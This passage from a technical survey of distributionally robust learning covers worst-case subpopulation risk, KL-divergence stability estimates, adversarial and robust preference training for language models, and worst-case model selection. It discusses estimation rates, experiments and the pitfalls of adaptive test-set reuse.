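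For the model with a loss of 2 on 5 percent of people, $W_\alpha$ is $0.1+0.095/\alpha$ for any α of at least 5 percent. $\alpha^*$ is about 24 percent if the highest acceptable loss is 0.5, and about 11 percent if it is 1. Since $W_\alpha$ falls as α grows, a simple search finds $\alpha^*$, and the same regression works for every α.

The published estimator of $\alpha^*$ leaves out the debiasing correction. With the regression that pulls its predictions a fifth of the way to the average, the loss limit of 0.5 gives a certificate of 20 percent instead of 24, even though a group of 20 percent could have an average loss of 0.575. One remedy would be to compute the corrected estimate of $W_\alpha$ at many values of $\alpha$ and read the certificate off that curve.

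Li and colleagues show that averaging the curve of $W_\alpha$ over different shares, and then taking the worst of a set of such averages, can reproduce a broad family of criteria known in finance as coherent risk measures. The higher-moment criterion that Duchi and colleagues use for training belongs to this family and gives some weight to arbitrarily small subpopulations.

### The smallest shift that breaks a model

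Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, also start from an acceptable level of performance, but they measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $U$ be the random cost of a system. Its stability at a threshold $y$ is the smallest divergence that raises the average cost to $y$:

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[U]\ge y\big\}.$$

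They compare this with sensitivity analysis in medicine. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible partly because an unrecorded factor would have had to be implausibly strong to produce the observed link. Similarly, a system is stable if only a large shift can break it.

A classical duality formula turns the search over distributions into a search over one number:

$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda U}]\big\}.$$

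The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each cost by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, so it puts more weight on high costs. To estimate the stability, Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over $n$ observed costs. This avoids estimating the density of the costs, which would converge more slowly.

The error can shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, even though each example provides a single number, because $e^{\lambda U}$ grows so quickly that a few rare costs can dominate its average. For example, if the costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best $\lambda$ is $1-1/y$, and the variance of $e^{\lambda U}$ is infinite when $y \ge 2$.

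Namkoong and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithms, for costs whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution. If the tail shrinks roughly like $e^{-\gamma u}$ and the shape parameter is $a$, which lies between ½ and 1, the best possible rate is

$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\;a/(\gamma y)\}}.$$

The table evaluates this for $\gamma=1$ and $a$ close to 1, together with the stability of the exponential distribution.

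| Threshold, in multiples of the mean | Stability | Exponent of $n$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 1.61 | −0.25 | 16 times |
| 10 | 6.70 | −0.10 | 1,024 times |

At a threshold of ten times the mean, the rate is the same as for the Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions, although the cost has only one dimension. Nearly two thirds of samples of 10,000 examples contain no cost as high as 10. No reweighting of such a sample can raise its average to 10, so the estimated stability is infinite. Capping λ keeps the estimate finite but doesn't add the missing information about the tail.

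The lower bound comes from the same problem. Namkoong and colleagues construct two distributions that have nearly the same shape up to a high cost but different tails beyond it. Their stabilities differ, but a sample rarely contains enough of the tail to distinguish them. At a fixed threshold, lighter tails make the problem harder because high costs are rarer. If the tail rate γ is also unknown, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order $1/\log n$. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million.

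The rates for subpopulations are faster because the weights cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so finite variance of the loss is enough to control the sampling noise. The divergence allows much larger weights on rare costs. If the cost is bounded, as classification error is, $e^{\lambda U}$ has finite variance for every λ, and the rate returns to $n^{-1/2}$ at a fixed threshold below the highest cost.

Namkoong and colleagues test the measure on rules for scheduling three types of jobs on one server. A neural network trained on the simulator has the lowest average cost, 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple priority rule and 2,337 for serving jobs in order of arrival. At a threshold of about twice the network's average cost, the priority rule is slightly more stable (0.236) than the network (0.225), and serving jobs in order of arrival is the least stable (0.108). The priority rule is also more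 robust than the network in simulations of five specific changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

In a second application, they predict whether low-income Americans have recently visited a doctor, and let only ten of the 396 recorded variables shift. The loss is now a conditional risk, which they first estimate with a regression, as in the subpopulation problem. They don't debias this estimate, and their theorem doesn't cover the regression step because it assumes observed losses.

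| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability at an error of 44 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

These scores alone give little information about subpopulations. A subpopulation with share α has a divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the whole population, so a stability of 0.97 rules out an error of 44 percent in any group larger than 38 percent of the population. But an average error of 15 percent already rules out that error in any group larger than 34 percent.

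The scores are more useful for comparing models. On data from later years, the boosted trees deteriorated substantially while the other two models held up. Namkoong and colleagues attribute this to the trees' heavy reliance on the number of home visits by health workers, a variable whose distribution changed over time. However, the scores made logistic regression look considerably more stable than the random forest in 2015, and the two performed about equally well afterwards.

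## Worst-case training and worst-case evaluation of large models

The fast rates for training at a fixed radius assume that the learner can solve the inner maximization. For a large neural network, this maximization takes a lot of computation and gives only an approximate answer.

### Searching for the worst case at every step

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training usually searches for the worst change to each example by moving the input a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step needs another forward and backward pass, so training with a ten-step search takes about eleven times as much computation.

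Large models are therefore trained with shorter searches. *Generalist++* (2025) attributes the scarcity of adversarial training on large datasets to the computation it requires, and cuts the search from ten steps to three for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Its adversarially trained baseline, a ResNet-50, classifies 64.0 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the paper's method raises this to 65.5 percent. With ordinary training, the same network reaches about 76 percent.

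*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) applies adversarial training to InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model that answers questions about images. Training runs for 9,000 iterations with 24 images each on one machine with four processors. The search for the worst-case change to an image takes only two steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, so it ends within 4/255 of where it started. One of the main runs allows changes of 12, apparently in the same units, so the search can reach only a small part of the allowed changes.

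An approximate search is meant to find a difficult example rather than the exact maximum, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes about its own sampling method. Training with such a search can still make a network more robust, but the earlier guarantees no longer apply because the training objective is no longer an upper bound on the risk.

Using more data does not seem to be a good substitute for worst-case training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowers the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percent, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 13.4 percent. On this trend, going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate about as much as making the model ten times as large. The models also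 differ in other ways, and some trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets are more robust than others trained on much larger ones. The attacks include masks, image corruptions and changes of style, so their success rates do not measure the worst case over a Wasserstein ball.

### Why the exact formulas do not carry over

The finite convex programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require the loss to be the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the data. Stefansson and colleagues note that even the squared loss of a linear model fails this condition, because it curves upwards. They can still solve the problem efficiently because the adversary only needs to move an input in the direction that changes the prediction fastest, which leaves a one-dimensional search with a single peak.

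In a deep network, the most damaging direction changes from one input to the next, and the loss along it can have many peaks. Networks with ReLU activations and a piecewise linear loss meet the condition, since any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of finitely many concave ones. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the network's depth, which makes the exact program impractical. The cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use curves upwards, like the squared loss, and fails the condition. Even if the inner problem were solved exactly, the loss would not be convex in the network's weights, so training could still stop at a poor local minimum.

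Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, reduce the computation with a method that requires each piece of the loss to be convex in the decision as well as concave in the data. For each new example in a stream, the method finds a nearly worst-case distribution around the data so far and then improves the decision by one gradient step, instead of solving the whole problem again.

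For the Wasserstein distance of order 1 in more than two dimensions, their bound on the excess worst-case risk shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is slow because the proof bounds the average Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. In return, the bound depends on the steepness of the loss only at the best decision, rather than at every decision in the class.

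A simulated experiment on ordering stock suggests the bound is loose. Demand is one-dimensional and the Wasserstein distance has order 2, so the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, or by a factor of about 6 between 10 and 10,000 observations. The measured excess fell from 0.026 to 0.0000055, a factor of about 4,700. This was an easy case because demand took only five values.

### When no loss is left to reweight

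Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly. If every training example has zero loss, then so does every reweighting of the examples that an adversary could choose. The worst-case risk over subpopulations is therefore zero on the training data, and so is its gradient.

Suppose two networks both reach this point, but on new data one is wrong for 5 percent of people in every group and the other is wrong for 30 percent of people in a small group. Worst-case training cannot distinguish them, because the difference appears only on examples outside the training set. Li and colleagues cite both this kind of overfitting and the $n^2$ variables as reasons why training against the worst conditional risk does not scale to deep networks. Stopping training early or penalizing the weights can keep some losses above zero, but the result then depends on how early training stops or how heavily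 the weights are penalized.

A Wasserstein adversary can also move an example to a nearby point where the loss is still high. This advantage disappears if the method replaces the search for such points with a penalty on the gradient of the loss at the training points, as the preference methods below do. A squared loss has zero gradient wherever the network fits the label exactly. For a logistic loss, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss as the fit improves, unless the network also becomes steeper.

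### Robust preference training of language models

Developers often finish training a language model with preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected response, minus the same log-ratio for a fixed reference model. The loss is

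$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the model may depart from the reference.

Future users may not prefer the same responses as the people who labeled the training data. To guard against this, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the worst-case DPO loss over a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball around the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) does the same for REBEL, a method that generates new responses during training and fits the difference between their rewards by least squares. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups both methods with robust control, where the ball contains possible laws of motion instead of possible preferences.

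Both methods approximate the worst-case problem rather than solve it exactly. For the Wasserstein ball, they add a penalty to the average loss equal to the radius times the root mean square gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The theorem behind this step assumes a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, so it does not justify this approximation at a fixed radius chosen for a real shift in preferences.

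For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the methods weight each example in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger adversary. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005 in some experiments. An example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's then gets about 22,000 times the weight. The method can therefore end up training on very few comparisons, and some of these may have a high loss only because their labels are wrong.

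The choice of ball also determines which kinds of change the method covers. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a transport cost between texts may not match what people consider similar. A Kullback–Leibler ball avoids this problem but does not protect against preferences absent from the data.

### The rates claimed for preference training

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Their proof first bounds the error in the worst-case loss at order $n^{-1/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best parameters, so taking a square root gives the $n^{-1/4}$ bound on the parameters. For ordinary DPO, one can bound the gradient directly and avoid this step.

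Sahu and Wells claim that the robust problem also avoids slow convergence with dimension. Their error is of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ for $D$ parameters, up to logarithms, and they conclude that the robust problem is statistically no harder than the ordinary one. Part of their argument uses the dual formula, in which the adversary adds only one scalar variable to the problem.

They also point to a gap in the earlier proof. Xu and colleagues bound the sampling error for one fixed model, then apply that bound to the model that training selects, without accounting for the optimizer's curse. A correct proof needs a bound that holds for all candidate parameters at once, and that bound depends on $D$.

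The earlier bound also depends on the number of parameters, though less visibly. Both papers assume that the model scores responses by a weighted sum of $D$ known features, and that the mean squared difference between the two responses in a pair is at least some $\lambda>0$ in every direction of the feature space. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4. That squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along $D$ orthogonal directions, so $\lambda$ can be at most $4/D$. The earlier bound on the squared error is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so it grows at least in proportion to $D$.

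The constants are also large. With ten features, $\beta=0.1$, parameter vectors of length at most 1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound of Xu and colleagues exceeds the greatest possible squared error until $n$ reaches about 1.7 million.

Both theorems cover only a limited range of shifts, because the condition on $\lambda$ must hold for every distribution in the ball. Suppose the distance has order 2 and measures movement in the feature space, and the adversary may use any feature vectors of length up to 1. The adversary can then pick the direction in which the two feature vectors are smallest on average and set both components in that direction to zero. This requires a radius of at most $\sqrt{2/D}$, or 0.045 for 1,000 features. The responses then no longer differ in that direction, so the condition fails. The theorems therefore apply only to balls that shrink as the number of features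 grows.

Neither rate contains $n^{-1/d}$, which agrees with the earlier results for a class with a fixed number of parameters. But real language models learn their own features, and the theorems do not show how much data they need.

### Measured gains on language models

Both papers simulate a change in preferences with GPT-2, an early language model. A classifier scores each text for anger and for fear, and the training labels come from a mixture that gives anger a weight of 0.1. The test then raises anger's weight step by step. Ordinary DPO scores well near the training mixture but does worse as the weight moves away from it, while the robust versions are more stable. Sahu and Wells find that REBEL with a chi-squared ball is the most stable.

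Both also train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, then score it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Both again report higher scores for the robust methods. The scores in these experiments come from trained reward models, so they show robustness to a change in the scoring formula, which may be easier to handle than a change in the people using the system.

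Xu and colleagues also tested larger Llama models on six public benchmarks. The next table gives the six-benchmark average and three of the individual scores. For the largest model, it shows the better of two Kullback–Leibler settings.

| Model and training | Average | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary DPO | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
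| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, ordinary DPO | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Reweighting helped much more than the Wasserstein penalty, although it reduced the score for multistep reasoning at 8 billion parameters. There is no Wasserstein result at that size because it required too much computation. The benchmarks measure skills, not agreement with a new group of users. The comparison also leaves out the models before preference training, so the robust versions may have scored higher partly because they lost less of the original models' abilities.

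Sahu and Wells report that their methods also do better on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference judgements that they did not train on. Their methods use a different loss function from robust DPO and, unlike it, generate new responses during training, so only the comparison with ordinary REBEL isolates the effect of the ambiguity set.

### Evaluating models that someone else has trained

A developer can also train models by whatever methods work best and use the worst case only to choose among them. When the worst case is over subpopulations, this requires only running each trained model once on the test examples and fitting a regression to its losses, with no difficult search.

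Evaluating a deep network over a Wasserstein ball is harder because the evaluator still has to search around each test point, though only once rather than at every training step. If the search misses the worst point, the estimated worst-case loss is too low, so a failed attack does not prove the model is safe.

Li and colleagues tested their subpopulation method on two problems, using models that are now several years old. The first problem is predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. The data cover 4,788 patients, and the loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose. The worst case ranges over subpopulations defined by all the recorded characteristics, including genetic ones.

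Linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees had similar losses, both on average and on small subpopulations, so the evaluation supported using the simplest model. But the loss on the worst 5 percent of patients was up to six times the average, and choosing a different one of the four models would not have avoided this.

Five percent of this dataset is only about 240 patients, and the regression has to identify them from many characteristics. The published error bars show how much the result varies over 50 random seeds, but not how much it would change with a different sample of patients.

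### Four satellite models that looked alike

The second problem is to assign satellite images to 62 types of building or land use. Li and colleagues evaluated four networks on 11,483 held-out images from 2003 to 2013, then checked their choice of network on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the networks had learned general image features from ImageNet. The fourth used CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions.

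| Model | Loss, past images | Accuracy, past images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later African images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant training, which penalizes features whose best classifier differs between regions or periods, had the lowest average loss on the past images but was the least accurate model on the later ones. CLIP had the lowest estimated loss on the worst subpopulations, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations became smaller, and it was the most accurate on the later images. On the African images its loss was 3.08, compared with 4.46 to 5.61 for the other models.

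This is encouraging, but it is a single choice among four models, and a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier work had found it unusually robust. The later images also involve changes over time that reweighting the older images may not reproduce, so the theory does not guarantee that the ranking will carry over.

### A comparison on hospital records

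Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested both worst-case training and worst-case selection. They predicted hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions in five tasks from three databases, the largest covering 212,140 patients. The groups were defined in advance by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, so the methods did not have to find hidden subpopulations.

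The baseline was ordinary training on all the data. The alternatives were a separate model for each group, equal amounts of data from each group, selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of distributionally robust training. With few exceptions, the alternatives did not improve on the baseline overall, for individual groups or for the worst group. The robust methods often did slightly worse than the simpler alternatives and needed more tuning.

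Differences in risk between the groups may explain part of this result. In the largest database, 4.1 percent of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6 percent of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted exactly these rates for every patient in each group would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. An adversary that selects groups by loss alone will therefore keep selecting the older patients, even if the model already predicts their outcomes as well as possible. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this unavoidable part of the loss, but that version did not consistently beat ordinary training either.

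Selecting models by their worst-group performance did not help much. When predicting deaths in the largest database, it raised the overall area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, by about 0.007. It did not improve the worst group's score and made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

The candidates in this study all learned from the same records with similar networks, whereas CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection than the other satellite models. Selecting among candidates can help more when they differ in this way. Pfohl and colleagues caution that robust training might do better with small datasets, simpler models or extremely unbalanced groups, which they did not test.

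### The cost of choosing among many candidates

If someone fixes $K$ candidates before looking at the test data, a union bound covers all of them at once. For losses between 0 and 1, the error in every average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table uses 95 percent confidence. The last column treats each candidate's worst group as a fixed set of 500 test examples, which is 5 percent of 10,000, and leaves out errors in identifying that group.

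| Candidates | Error with 10,000 examples | Error with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.132 |

The error grows like $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from four candidates to a million increases it by a factor of 1.9. Keeping the error unchanged would take about 3.4 times as much data. Worst-case evaluation has a larger error because only the worst group's losses count, but that error grows just as slowly with the number of candidates.

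The winner's score is still too optimistic. If four candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score overstates the winner's true performance by about one standard error on average. With a million such candidates, the gap is nearly five standard errors. Scoring the winner on a fresh test set removes this bias.

### When evaluation turns back into training

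The formula no longer applies in this form if the developer uses the scores to design the next candidate. If each round of testing reveals only whether a new model beat the previous one, $k$ rounds can produce $2^k$ sequences of answers, and each may lead to a different next model. The bound then has to cover $2^k$ candidates, so its error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 rounds, the error is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for a million candidates fixed in advance.

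An extreme example shows that this can happen. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in two equally common classes, and a developer has 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. The developer tests each classifier, reverses the answers of any that scored below 50 percent, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combination will score about 60 percent on the test set, although its accuracy on new images is still 50 percent. The developer learned a little about the test labels from each score, and the vote combined that information.

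Real tuning is rarely this wasteful, but the developer is still fitting the models to the test data, so the number of models the process could have produced matters, as it does in training. Worst-case scores are especially vulnerable to this overfitting because a developer who keeps repairing the worst group is adapting to a small part of the test set. Keeping some test data unused until the end avoids the problem but increases the error in each estimate.

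Even a perfect evaluation can only identify the best of the candidate models, and that model may still perform badly. The best satellite model still misclassified 62 percent of the later African images, and all four warfarin models had high losses on the worst 5 percent of patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data from the groups on which a model performs badly, or recording new information that makes their outcomes easier to predict.
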